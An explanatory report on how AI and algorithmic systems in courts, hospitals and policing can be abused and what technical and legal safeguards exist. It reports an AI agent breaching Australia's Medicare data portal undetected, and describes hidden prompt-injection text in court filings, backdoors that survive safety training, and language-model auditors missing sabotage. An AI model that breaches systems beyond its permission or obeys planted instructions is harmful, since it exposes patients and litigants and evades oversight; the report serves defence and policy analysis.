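Hackers have also broken into systems that hold information about suspects, witnesses and patients. The best-documented harm to targeted individuals came from hackers reading data rather than altering it.

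In 2025 the US Justice Department's inspector general reported that a hacker working for the Sinaloa drug cartel had helped it find informants in Mexico City in 2018. The hacker watched who went in and out of the US embassy, picked out an FBI official, and used the official's phone number to obtain call records and the phone's location. The hacker also used the city's cameras to follow the official and see whom the official met. The cartel used this information to intimidate, and in some instances kill, potential informants and witnesses.

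The cartel's use of cameras and phone records is a confirmed case of an outsider turning official surveillance against particular people, with fatal results. The cartel obtained true information rather than tampering with a decision, and a person can follow someone on camera without machine learning. Facial recognition software would make this faster, as the Moscow police have shown.

Also in 2025, the US federal courts acknowledged attacks on the system that stores their case files. The system holds sealed documents, some of which can identify people secretly helping prosecutors, and press reports said the intruders might have exposed such names. Early reports said the intruders might also have altered a few case records. Altered records would threaten defendants more directly, since a false entry about a missed hearing or an earlier conviction could influence a judge or a risk score. It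 is unclear whether anyone has used the stolen information against an informant.

The magazine Information Age reported in November 2026 that an AI agent run by OpenAI had breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June, and that the government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor, so the incident is weak evidence of harm to patients, but it shows that an AI agent can get into a health system without anyone having chosen a victim.

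### Attacks by outsiders on a chosen person

A litigant who hides an instruction in a lawsuit is targeting a particular opponent. It is harder to tell whether an outsider has ever altered a diagnosis, a risk score or a police match to harm a chosen person. Few such attacks would become public even if they happened.

Whether an attack is discovered depends heavily on who can see the evidence. A court filing stays on record as the litigant sent it, both sides have a copy, and in Connecticut reporters could download Elliott's documents and find the hidden text themselves. None of this is true of a scan or a risk score. The patient's file is confidential, the patient rarely examines the original image, and no opponent is checking for manipulation. If courts report dozens of attacks and hospitals report none, the difference may have more to do with how easily attacks are found than with how many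 are attempted.

A successful attack on a hospital would also look like a mistake. If someone removed a tumour from a patient's scan, the hospital might investigate the radiologist who missed it, and would find a scan that showed no tumour. Unless the hospital had kept a separate copy from before the tampering, it might have no reason to suspect anyone else.

Organisations may also keep quiet about break-ins they discover. A hospital, for example, has to consider lawsuits and its reputation. Even if it reports that someone gained access, it may never establish whether they changed anything. In the Medicare case, the government did not learn for about three months that someone had breached its own portal.

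Such attacks may also be rare because a failure at any step, from gaining access to getting past human review, wastes the effort or exposes the attacker. Most people with a grudge lack the skills, and most hackers want money, which they can get by stealing records or locking a hospital out of its computers.

Someone who wants to hurt a particular person usually has simpler methods. A false report to the police needs no technical knowledge, and a violent gang that knows where a witness lives doesn't need to alter the witness's medical records. The cartel used a capable hacker and its access to a city's cameras to find its victims.

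The availability of easier methods is probably the most important of these explanations, since it applies even to skilled, well-funded attackers. It is also the most likely to weaken. If hospitals and courts rely more on software and less on people who know the patient or defendant, changing a record will have more effect. AI agents that can break into systems will also make changing records cheaper, and an attacker who wanted to harm one person might no longer need to hire a hacker.

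## What technical checks and audits can catch

Engineers have proposed safeguards for nearly every step from the original data to the decision. Each works against only some abusers, and few have been tested against a real attacker.

### Signing a scan

A digital signature lets a radiologist's computer check that a scan hasn't changed since the scanner signed it. The basic method appears in NEMA's *DICOM PS3.15 2026c* (2026), the security part of the standard that most medical imaging equipment follows.

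1. The scanner runs the scan through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. Changing even one pixel gives a different fingerprint.
2. The scanner encrypts the fingerprint with a private key, a secret number stored on the machine. The result is the signature.
3. The scanner adds the signature to the file, along with a certificate that contains the matching public key and names the key's owner. It can also add a timestamp from an outside service.
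4. The file goes to the hospital's archive and then to the radiologist's workstation.
5. The workstation computes the fingerprint of the file it received, uses the public key to recover the original fingerprint from the signature, and compares the two. If they differ, the file has changed since the scanner signed it.

An intruder who alters the scan after step 3 can't produce a valid new signature without the private key. Mirsky and colleagues, who intercepted scans in a working hospital, considered signatures the best way to detect the kind of tampering they had demonstrated.

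But the signature shows only that the file is the one the scanner signed. If a technician alters the image before step 1, or scans a different person under the victim's name, the false scan still gets a valid signature. Service or installation engineers typically set up the key, according to NEMA's *DICOM PS3.15 2024c* (2024), and one who kept a copy could sign forged scans. The standard also allows a second signature that identifies the technician or physician through a login or smart card. This wouldn't prevent the fraud, but it would give investigators a name to start with.

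An attacker can also delete the signature. *Cybersecurity in PACS and Medical Imaging*, a 2020 review, points out that this would avoid detection in a hospital that uses both signed and unsigned images. A watermark, a faint signal hidden in the pixels, is harder to remove and can be designed to break when someone edits the image. However, it lowers image quality, and manufacturers have no common standard for it.

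Digital signatures have been part of the imaging standard since 2001, but Mirsky and colleagues wrote in 2019 that they had never seen a hospital archive use them. The 2020 review found that very few scanners could produce them. Hospitals had little reason to demand the feature while most of their other machines lacked it, so manufacturers had little reason to offer it. It is unclear how many hospitals use signatures now. A hospital can connect a small computer to an older scanner to sign its images, but a device hidden between the two could alter the images before they are signed.

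Signatures also typically lose their value within a few years, as computers and code-breaking improve. In a joint statement on December 5, 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic (2026) said they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses weren't an immediate threat to the public and didn't affect the US post-quantum standards. They didn't name the affected algorithms, so the statement doesn't show whether signatures on medical scans are at risk.

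### Provenance records for photographs

Police and courts also rely on photographs and videos from other people's cameras. A provenance record is a verifiable record of where a file came from and what was done to it. The best-known system, C2PA (named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity), attaches signed provenance records to images.

In August 2025 Nikon added C2PA records to one of its cameras. Within weeks, a photographer named Adam Horshack got his camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025). Nikon suspended the service and revoked the certificates, but the available checking tools still accepted the picture unless a user told them to look for revoked certificates.

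The problem extended beyond Nikon. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, found that programs that followed the C2PA rules would accept records signed with certificates known to be compromised. They also found that someone could alter the recorded time, that different programs gave inconsistent results, and that the coalition certified products without a technical review. Version 2.3 of the standard includes some of their proposed fixes. A valid record is therefore useful evidence of where a photograph came from, but a court shouldn't treat it as proof.

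### Access logs

The main technical check on insiders is the access log, which records who opened or changed a file and when. In the first seven months of 2018, a monitoring system at a large US medical centre flagged 444 employees for opening the records of patients they weren't treating, according to *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access*. A system that looks for this would miss a doctor or nurse who tampered with their own patient's records.

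US police logs contain more evidence of deliberate abuse. Flock sells police departments cameras that read licence plates and store the sightings in a searchable database. Shapiro (2026) reports in *NC police officer allegedly used Flock license plate cameras* that police in Mooresville, North Carolina, audited their own searches and found that an officer had allegedly tracked her boyfriend's ex-wife.

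Outsiders have found other cases. Prosecutors in Milwaukee allege that an officer searched 179 times for a woman he was dating and her former partner, entering "investigation" as the reason each time. One of the two people discovered the searches on Have I Been Flocked, a website that publishes police search logs obtained through records requests, according to IBTimes UK's *Police Surveillance Abuse Exposed as Officers Face Allegations*. The Institute for Justice's *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests* reports that a Florida sergeant faces charges after a reporter noticed unusual patterns in public logs.

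These officers allegedly looked people up without changing any data, but a log can also record changes, such as a new threshold for a risk score. A log helps only if somebody reads it and doubts the stated reasons. An insider who uses a colleague's login will leave the colleague's name in the log, and an intruder may try to alter the log.

### Hidden text in documents

A court can remove hidden instructions from a filing before its AI reads it. Software can turn each page into a picture and read the words from the picture, so that white text on a white page never reaches the model. It can also compare the words from the picture with the characters stored in the file and flag any that a person couldn't see, which gives the court evidence against whoever filed the document.

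Brazilian courts have caught dozens of hidden commands with detection software. This is some of the best evidence that a check on inputs can work against real abusers, although nobody knows how many the software missed.

Neither method stops an instruction written in visible text, for example in the middle of a hospital file so long that nobody will read all of it. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* also recommends screening inputs for known attack phrases, but an attacker can get around this with new wording.

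A stronger protection is to limit what the model can do. In the review's example, a hospital assistant can draft a change to a patient's medicines but can't apply it until a clinician approves. This protects the patient even if the model follows the attacker's instructions, as long as the clinician notices that the change is wrong.

### Checks on the model

Before a hospital installs a model, its staff can ask where the training data came from. The same review proposes that suppliers document where their data came from, how it was filtered, and the origin of any existing model they built on, much as drug manufacturers have to account for their ingredients. This would make it harder for an outsider to slip in false examples. It would do little against the insiders Abtahi and colleagues worry about, such as radiology technicians and records staff, because they contribute data as part of their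 jobs and their false examples would be documented as coming from a trusted source.

In adversarial testing, staff or hired specialists attack the model before anyone else does, using inputs such as altered images or hidden instructions. Developers can then train the model on those attacks, which makes it harder to fool but can't prepare it for every new method. Testing is most useful against litigants and hackers, because the testers can try the same kinds of input. It is less useful against a dishonest supplier, because some backdoors can't be found with any practical number of queries. The review also cites research by Anthropic in which backdoors survived the main methods of safety training, so a hospital can't assume that further training will remove one.

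A hospital could also run a second, independent model and have a doctor review the cases where the two disagree. Abtahi and colleagues propose comparing models from several suppliers, or a new version of a model with older ones. Someone who poisoned one model might have no access to the others. Abtahi and colleagues describe the scheme as unvalidated and haven't assessed its cost. Models often disagree even when no one has tampered with them, so the doctor would have to review many cases that don't involve tampering. If someone has altered the scan itself, both models may make the same mistake.

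The second model also has to come from someone with no stake in the result. Chou and colleagues tested a procedure called Reconcile, which finds groups of people about whom two models disagree, compares the predictions with what happened to similar people, corrects the model that was further off, and repeats. When the researchers chose the second model to reverse a particular defendant's result, both models eventually agreed on the reversed decision for 31% of defendants in the COMPAS data, compared with 7.5% when they chose it at random from equally accurate models. Part of this difference is because a random model often agreed with the first one from the start.

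### What an auditor has to see

Chou and colleagues studied how someone could target a person by editing a finished model's parameters, or by training many models and picking a convenient one. They also worked out what an auditor would need to detect each method.

Documents and sample outputs reveal neither an edit nor a self-serving choice of model. A developer can describe the edit as "post-processing" and the choice as an ordinary search for a good model. A black-box audit, in which the auditor can query the model but not see inside it, doesn't reveal them either. The auditor could enter the target's record and see a high score, but couldn't tell what score an honest model would have given.

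With the training code and data, the auditor can rerun the training and reproduce the unedited model, which exposes the edit. But if the developer picked the model from a search and didn't edit it, the rerun will match the disclosed model exactly. To detect that selection, the auditor also needs a search plan that the developer registered before the search began.

This analysis assumes that developers avoid outright lies because they fear the penalties. A developer willing to lie could show the auditor one model and use another. Rerunning the training wouldn't reveal the backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues hid in a model's random numbers, unless the auditor supplied those numbers. Auditors with access can also miss problems. Chou and colleagues cite research in which language models, used as auditors, frequently missed sabotage.

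They then surveyed 54 laws, guidance documents and standards in ten fields, including insurance, hiring, forensic DNA analysis and bail. None requires developers to register their search in advance. Rules in every field require some documentation, but most guarantee little else. The researchers used a language model to find the rules initially and reviewed the results by hand, so they may have missed some. The table shows some rules that apply to courts and public bodies.

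| Rule | What outsiders are guaranteed | What they may get on request or in some cases |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho law on bail and sentencing risk tools | The model and its training data | No further level listed |
| California law on pretrial risk tools | The model or its formula | No further level listed |
| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | Documentation | The model and its training data |
| Canada's directive on automated decisions | Documentation | Black-box testing |
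| US federal rule on disclosure in criminal cases | Documentation | Code and data to rerun the training |
| US guidance to federal agencies on using AI | Nothing, since the agency reviews itself | No further level listed |

Even Idaho's law, the most open of these, wouldn't reveal that a supplier had trained hundreds of models and kept the one that gave the desired result.

### Committing in advance

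Pre-registration, which means registering a plan in advance, is already routine in drug trials. The developer of a risk score would file a plan with an outside body, listing the data, the types of model, the settings to try and the rule for choosing the final model. An auditor could later check that the model in use was the one the plan would have selected. The rule for choosing matters most, because a plan that only listed the options would leave the developer free to pick among them.

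A developer could cheat by secretly running the search, seeing which plan produced the desired result, and then registering that plan. An outside body could make this harder by drawing the random numbers for training after registration.

Chou and colleagues consider pre-registration easy for a one-off analysis, such as a DNA comparison in a criminal case. It is less suitable for a system that its supplier keeps updating, because even the system's aims may change. For those systems, they recommend keeping dated versions. If a patient or defendant contests a decision, the operator can examine the model used at the time and can't substitute a more convenient one. The archive should also include the thresholds and other rules, since ICE changed its detention tool's recommendations by rewriting rules.

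A developer that can't share its training data may be able to provide a proof of training, which is evidence, usually cryptographic, that a particular training run produced the model. Such a proof would expose an edit made after training. However, the developer still supplies the data and could design it to produce the desired result, and the proof doesn't cover models the developer discarded.

Joshua Kroll and colleagues proposed a related safeguard called "procedural regularity", which Kroll's 2015 thesis, *Accountable Algorithms*, set out. Chou and colleagues describe it as committing to a procedure before any training or evaluation. An agency could also commit to the finished decision rule by publishing a cryptographic commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. Nobody can read the rule from it, but the agency can't later swap the rule without the mismatch showing. A zero-knowledge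 proof, another cryptographic method, can show that a particular decision followed the sealed rule without revealing it.

A defendant could then be confident that the court had used the same rule for everyone, but couldn't tell whether the rule was fair or whether someone had falsified the record it used. A sealed rule could include a list of people to treat harshly, unless an inspector had read it first.

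### Cost, trade secrets and privacy

These safeguards all take money or staff time. Signatures require compatible scanners and someone to renew the keys, and a second model gives doctors more disagreements to review. But keeping dated copies of a model and its settings should be cheap, since the files already exist, so it would be a sensible first step for a hospital or court with little money.

Suppliers often object that inspection would reveal trade secrets. Courts don't always accept this, and five of the eight rulings on DNA software that Chou and colleagues list gave access to the source code. Secrecy is a better reason to avoid publishing a model than to refuse an inspection, because a supplier can show its code to an auditor bound by confidentiality.

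Patient privacy is a harder problem, because retraining a medical model to check it means giving someone the records of thousands of patients. Abtahi and colleagues argue that US and European privacy laws can also make it harder for hospitals to compare records and spot poisoned data. But those laws protect patients from snooping and from attackers who need personal details to choose a target. One compromise is to let an auditor work inside the hospital's systems and take away only the results. This protects the records but leaves the auditor dependent on what the hospital provides.

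### When the operator is the abuser

Most of these tools help an honest operator guard against dishonest employees, suppliers, litigants and hackers. They are much less useful when the operator is the abuser, because the operator usually controls the keys, the logs and the auditor's contract. For example, a hospital can sign a false scan with its own key, and a ministry can choose what its auditor sees.

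Published logs showed that the police chief of Braselton, Georgia, had made roughly 600 searches for the licence plates of a woman and her teenage daughter, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Police arrested him on charges including stalking, but he died before trial. An internal audit is a weak check on the person who runs the department, so the logs were useful because people outside the department could read them.

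That kind of outside check may be getting harder. Have I Been Flocked's *Two Tales of Real-World Flock Abuse* says that Flock, citing officers' safety, has removed names and licence plates from the logs that police forces share. The website campaigns against Flock, but if its account is right, another police force or a victim could no longer use those logs to spot an officer who repeatedly searched for the same car.

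The tools that can bind an operator place something outside its control, such as a registered plan, a published commitment or a copy of the model held by somebody else. An operator that intends abuse is unlikely to adopt them voluntarily. If ICE had been using a public commitment in June 2017, detainees' lawyers could have seen at once that the rule had changed, but not how. The commitment alone couldn't have made ICE reverse the change.

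## Legal safeguards and their limits when the state is the abuser

An operator that wants to abuse its own system can refuse most technical checks. A law can make these checks compulsory, and a court can order an agency to undo what it has done. But the operator is often part of a government, which also writes the laws, funds the regulators and may appoint the judges.

### What the EU forbids

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 bans some uses of AI. These bans have applied since February 2, 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. The Act's text, as published online by the Future of Life Institute, bans AI that predicts solely from profiling or character traits whether a person will commit a crime. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime if that assessment already rests on verifiable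 facts linked to criminal activity.

The ban would probably cover software that identifies likely offenders using only their age, address and friends. A police force could try to avoid the ban by adding a fact such as an old arrest, and courts will have to decide how much the prediction must depend on such facts.

The Act also restricts live face recognition by police in public places. Police may use it only to look for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, or to find suspects in crimes listed in the Act that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. National law must allow it, and a judge or independent authority must approve each use. In an emergency, police can start without approval if they request it within 24 hours. If the request is rejected, they must stop immediately and delete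 the results.

Under these rules, the Moscow police could not have searched the metro's cameras live for Nikolay Glukhin, the man with the cardboard figure. They could still have run photographs of him from Telegram through a face search, because the ban doesn't cover searches of existing pictures. The Act classes those searches as high-risk, so they are legal under certain conditions.

The Act might not cover a tool like ICE's at all. It defines AI as a system that infers from its input how to produce an output, and its introductory text excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. ICE's detention tool consisted of such rules. A European agency could therefore remove "release" as a possible recommendation from a hand-written formula without breaching the Act's bans or its duties on high-risk systems.

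### Duties that don't apply yet

Suppliers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. These systems include many used in policing, border control and courts, as well as many medical devices. Under the Future of Life Institute's *Article 14*, reviewers must be able to understand a system's limits, override its output and stop it. The design must also help them "remain aware" of automation bias. Warnings didn't reliably protect clinicians from this bias in experiments, so reviewers could still accept wrong advice even if a supplier meets this requirement.

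The rule on biometric identification requires two qualified people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, which might have prevented some of the American wrongful arrests. But police, border and asylum authorities can skip this step if it is disproportionate under EU or national law, so a government can excuse its own police from the check.

The law firm Lewis Silkin explains that high-risk systems must also resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their results, including by poisoning data or models. This should help against hackers, but it does not cover a ministry that changes the thresholds in its own system, because the ministry is not an unauthorised third party.

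These duties were originally due to apply to police and courts in August 2026, and to medical devices a year later. The EU has postponed them to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gives two main reasons: technical standards were late, and national governments had been slow to set up the bodies that would supervise and certify systems. By October, only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared, covering quality management, so suppliers still have no official standard for human oversight or security. The amendments left the bans on crime prediction and live face recognition unchanged.

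### Medical devices and the Utah pilots

The US Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explicit powers over the security of medical devices in December 2022. A company seeking clearance for a device with software that can connect to the internet must submit a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, show that it can supply security updates, and list the software components. These requirements cover applications made since March 2023, so hospitals can keep using older scanners that never met them. In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on AI devices that includes data poisoning among the threats for manufacturers to address.

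These safeguards protect against intruders. They would not have stopped Practice Fusion from selling influence over its opioid alert, because the software worked as the company intended. Prosecutors in that case relied on anti-kickback law.

It is unclear whether the FDA's rules cover the Doctronic prescribing software in Utah's pilot. Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, points out that the software fits the definition of a device in the FDA's guidance, although the agency had not commented publicly on the pilot. Utah takes another view, and the state senator behind the enabling law describes the principle as "doctor, not device" in the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*.

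If the software is a device, its maker needs FDA authorisation and has to meet the security requirements. If it is more like a doctor, state law governs it. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, Utah has made exceptions for the pilot to its laws on licensing, scope of practice, professional conduct and telehealth prescribing. The software could therefore avoid FDA regulation without taking on all of a doctor's obligations.

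The main safeguard left is an agreement between Doctronic and the state, which Sheppard Mullin's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* calls a "regulatory mitigation agreement". HLTH (2026) reports that a clinician reviews the first 250 refills, then 10% of cases, and eventually only random audits are done. Doctronic also has to send the state monthly reports. Patients aren't parties to the agreement and probably couldn't enforce it, though they might still be able to bring an ordinary negligence claim.

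A bill introduced in Congress in 2025 would let AI prescribe approved drugs under federal conditions, but only in states that also allow it. Quarles' *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals* notes that such a law might displace state pilots like Utah's.

### The right to an explanation in Europe

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that seriously affect a person. An operator could try to avoid it by having someone else make the final decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union limited this workaround in December 2023, in a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if another firm "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make or end a contract, according to Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*.

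The Court then ruled on how much the person may find out. A phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. According to the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the scoring company had to explain which of the customer's data it had used, and how, clearly enough for the customer to challenge the decision. Handing over the algorithm would not be enough. The Court suggested that explaining how different data would have changed the result might be appropriate.

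That is a counterfactual explanation, and experiments on loan and crime data have shown that a dishonest operator can manipulate it. The ruling is stronger on trade secrets. A company that wants to withhold something must show it to a court or regulator, which decides how much the person may see, and national law can't impose a blanket ban on access to trade secrets. PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* reports that a German court has since found that SCHUFA broke the law by failing to explain the factors and weights behind one consumer's score of 85.96%.

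A patient could use these rights against a hospital. A separate EU directive covers police and criminal courts. It also restricts fully automated decisions, but it lets governments withhold information, for example to protect an investigation. If the reasoning in the SCHUFA case applies there too, a risk score that judges follow closely would count as a decision in its own right, even if a judge signs the ruling.

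In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), a case about airline passengers' data, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that authorities could not select passengers for checks with self-learning software that changes its own criteria without human review. This was partly because such software might be too opaque for passengers to challenge in court.

### Secret scores in American courts

American defendants have weaker rights to see how a risk score works. In Wisconsin, a judge sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison after seeing a report from COMPAS, a commercial risk tool, that rated him high-risk. Loomis argued that he could not challenge a score whose formula the supplier kept secret.

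The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected his argument in *State v. Loomis* (2016). It reasoned that he could check the answers and public records used for the score, and that the sentencing judge had other reasons for the sentence. But it held that a score may not determine a sentence. It also required any report containing a score to warn judges that the formula is secret and that some studies have questioned whether such scores are fair to minorities. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

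Checking the inputs would let a defendant spot a conviction falsely listed on their record, which is one of the simplest forms of abuse. It would not reveal a changed threshold, or a model chosen because it gave that defendant a high score. The required warnings wouldn't reveal these either, since they are the same in every report.

Defendants have had more success with software that produces evidence for a trial. In 2016 a federal judge in New York ordered the city to show the defence the source code of its DNA program, the Forensic Statistical Tool. The defence's expert found an undisclosed step that dropped some data from the calculation. Nobody showed that this was deliberate, but only someone who could read the code was likely to find it.

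New Jersey's appeals court ordered prosecutors to give a defendant access to the source code of a commercial DNA program under a confidentiality order (*State v. Pickett*, 2021). In a later case, it ordered them to disclose details of a face recognition search, including the software's error rates (*State v. Arteaga*, 2023). Other courts have refused to order access to source code.

These rulings depend on a defendant's right to test the prosecution's evidence. That right is weaker at sentencing and at bail hearings, where judges use risk scores.

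### Brazil's rules for its courts

Brazil's National Council of Justice went further than Wisconsin in Resolution 615, which it adopted in March 2025. The resolution forbids courts to use AI whose results a human can't review. It also forbids them to use AI, in the reasoning for a judgment, to predict crime or reoffending from people's personality, characteristics or behaviour. Read literally, this rules out the kind of score the judge saw in Loomis's case.

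Judges may use generative AI to help write a ruling if they review the text and take responsibility for it. They need not mention the AI in the ruling, but the court's internal system must record its use for possible audits. A litigant who lost because of a hidden instruction in the other side's filing might therefore not know that AI was involved.

The resolution doesn't bind the police or the Supreme Federal Court, which the council doesn't oversee. The council could also repeal the bans by passing another resolution, without a vote in Congress.

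### A treaty with one ratification

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Parties to the treaty must keep their use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. By mid-2026 it had 21 signatories, including all the G7 countries, according to the Council of Europe, but only the EU had ratified it, on May 15, 2026.

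The treaty takes effect about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe. Four more ratifications are needed, at least three of them from member states, because the EU isn't one. Countries are still signing, and the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* lists Albania's signature in June 2026, but a signature alone doesn't bring the treaty into force. China hasn't signed. Glukhin was able to take a complaint to an international court under the older European Convention on Human Rights, but a victim could not do so under this treaty, even in a country that ratifies it.

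### National security and secrecy

The most obvious way for a hostile government to avoid the AI Act is to call its system a national security tool. The Act exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, "regardless of the type of entity" that uses it, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*. A government could claim that its face recognition system was exempt because a protest movement threatened the state.

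In *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Verfassungsblog, 2024), Plixavra Vogiatzoglou argues that this exemption may matter less than it seems. A system that police also use against ordinary crime has to comply with the Act, and security agencies often depend on commercial suppliers. In its 2020 ruling *La Quadrature du Net*, the Court of Justice held that EU law still applies when a government imposes duties on private companies to protect national security. The Court also distinguished serious threats to national security from the general risk of disorder or crime. But member states have no common definition of national security, and until somebody brings a case, national authorities and the European Commission have to enforce the exemption's limits. Vogiatzoglou cites the Pegasus spyware scandal as a bad precedent.

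The European Convention on Human Rights has no such blanket exemption, so a victim in a country that has ratified it could still complain of a violation, but would first have to find out that the system exists. The AI Act makes this harder, because police register their high-risk systems in a part of the EU's database that the public can't see.

Police officers lobbied for some of this secrecy. *Automating Authority*, a report by the civil liberties campaign group Statewatch, quotes an internal document in which an informal network of senior police officers takes credit for "important changes" in EU governments' position on the Act. These changes included exceptions to a duty to publish which AI systems police use or develop. The report also notes that the Act, as first adopted, exempted the EU's large police and migration databases until 2030.

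Each country mostly supervises its own police and courts. The 2026 amendments put the EU's AI Office in sole charge of certain systems built on general-purpose models, but not of AI for the administration of justice or many systems provided by police and border authorities, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Each country also decides how far its regulators may fine its public bodies, so a government that intends abuse could rule out such fines.

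### When the government controls the judges or the law

These rights offer little protection if judges obey the government or never see the case. China's camps in Xinjiang operated outside the ordinary courts, so people the police platform flagged could not ask a judge for an explanation. Glukhin won in Strasbourg only after Russia had left the convention that protected him.

An elected government can also change the law to suit itself. In March 2025 Hungary's parliament passed a law that allowed police to ban Pride marches and to use face recognition to identify people who attended them. Anyone who attended a banned march risked a fine of up to 200,000 forints, or about €500. Civil liberties groups argued that the law breached the AI Act. The government had a possible defence, since the Act's ban on live face recognition would not cover police who compared photographs after a march.

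Tens of thousands of people marched in Budapest that June despite a ban, and the police later said they would not fine them. The size of the crowd protected the marchers better than the AI Act did, and someone protesting alone would not have had that protection.

A government may not need new legislation to make risk assessments irrelevant. In 2025, ICE did so for many detainees by reinterpreting existing immigration law.

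### Governments that lost in court

Judges have nevertheless stopped or limited several government systems, usually by applying laws much older than the AI Act. In February 2020 a court in The Hague halted SyRI, a Dutch system that combined official records to flag people who might be committing benefit fraud. The government had refused to disclose how the risk model worked. The court held that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life, partly because nobody outside the government could verify the model. The government did not appeal.

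Six months later, the Court of Appeal in London ruled that South Wales Police had used live face recognition unlawfully, because the rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to place the cameras. The force rewrote its policy, changing how it chose its targets, and later resumed using the technology. In February 2023, Germany's Constitutional Court struck down Hamburg's law on automated analysis of police data and found a similar law in Hesse unconstitutional in its existing form.

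In Idaho, disabled people who received publicly funded care challenged the formula that set their budgets. The state at first refused to disclose it, calling it a trade secret. A federal judge ordered disclosure and, in 2016, ruled that the formula violated due process because its data was so unreliable. This was probably error rather than abuse, but a formula altered on purpose could be challenged the same way.

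Outsiders often had to fight for information before they could win anything else, as in *Velesaca v. Decker*, the New York case against ICE. A favourable outcome also works only if the government complies with it, and the settlement in that case didn't lead to more releases.

### What strict rules could cost

Some lawyers think the EU's AI Act already demands too much of high-risk systems. Raposo (2026) argues this in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, and adds that the 2026 amendments changed little except the deadlines. The EU has conceded that the burden of complying was "heavier than expected".

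Delay can harm patients and defendants too. A hospital that waits two years for certified software may miss cancers that the software would have found. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) estimates from New York City arrest data that an algorithm could reduce the number of people jailed before trial by up to 42% without increasing crime. If that is right, a rule that bars such a tool from court leaves people in jail unnecessarily.

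The 42% comes from a simulation in which the algorithm makes every decision, whereas the real tool in the Dane County trial didn't make the judge's decisions more accurate. A system's benefits are therefore uncertain until someone tests it, and the EU's rules require testing.

The rules also differ greatly in how much work they require. Certifying a diagnostic model can take months, while a short notice is enough to tell the public that a detention tool no longer recommends release. A duty to publish such changes would delay hardly any useful software, and it would have exposed ICE's change a year earlier. The duty would have to cover simple formulas as well as machine learning, and apply to the police and immigration agencies that current laws most often exempt.

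## Personal and collective AI advocates

Most people don't use the appeal rights they already have. In 2024, insurers on HealthCare.gov, the US government's insurance marketplace, denied about 85 million claims for care within their networks. Patients appealed about 263,000 of those denials, or about three in every thousand, according to KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026). An appeal takes time and knowledge, and people who are ill or in custody often have little of either.

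Several writers have proposed software to help people challenge these decisions, but they have no agreed name for it. Here, "AI advocate" means an AI that acts for the person or group affected by a decision, not for the body that makes it. A patient or defendant would give the advocate a copy of the decision and permission to request the file behind it. The advocate would identify the stated reasons, compare the facts with the person's own records, and check whether the decision followed the rules. It would then get a second opinion from another model or a human expert and draft a challenge. A collective advocate would do this for many people and compare their cases. Tools now in use do only parts of this.

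### Where the idea comes from

Etzioni and Etzioni (2016), in *Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values*, called for "AI Guardians", programs that oversee other programs. They argued that people can't keep up with systems that are opaque and continue to learn after release. Some guardians would investigate failures or audit a hospital's treatment decisions, and others would enforce the law.

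Nearly all of these guardians would work for a system's owners and users, or for courts and police. The exception is the "ethics bot", which follows its user's values, but it guides machines that the user owns, such as a car. An auditor that reports to the hospital is little help to a patient the hospital is cheating. Etzioni and Etzioni also point out that a guardian doesn't need to be smarter than the system it guards, just as a circuit breaker is simpler than the wiring it protects. A program that compared a defendant's file with court records could find a conviction listed in error without understanding the model that used it.

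Richard Whitt, a Mozilla Fellow, proposes a "Personal AI" that represents the individual. If an institution's AI refused someone a loan or lengthened their prison sentence, for example, the Personal AI would ask it why, examine the same evidence and challenge the reasoning. *Assistive AI for Augmenting Human Decision-Making* (Gyöngyössy, Török and colleagues, 2024) similarly proposes giving individuals and communities an AI tool to protect themselves, overseen by legally accountable boards.

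The most developed version is in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* by Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025). They expect large internet companies to offer AI agents that shop, search and communicate for people while serving the companies' interests. They want people to have "agent advocates" instead, which would act only for the user and run on the user's own hardware or in an encrypted private cloud. They compare such an agent to a lawyer, who represents one side, rather than a matchmaker, who goes back and forth between two. Their paper is about online platforms. Unlike a dissatisfied platform user, who can at least try to leave, a defendant can't leave a court, so an advocate there would need rights that the court has to respect.

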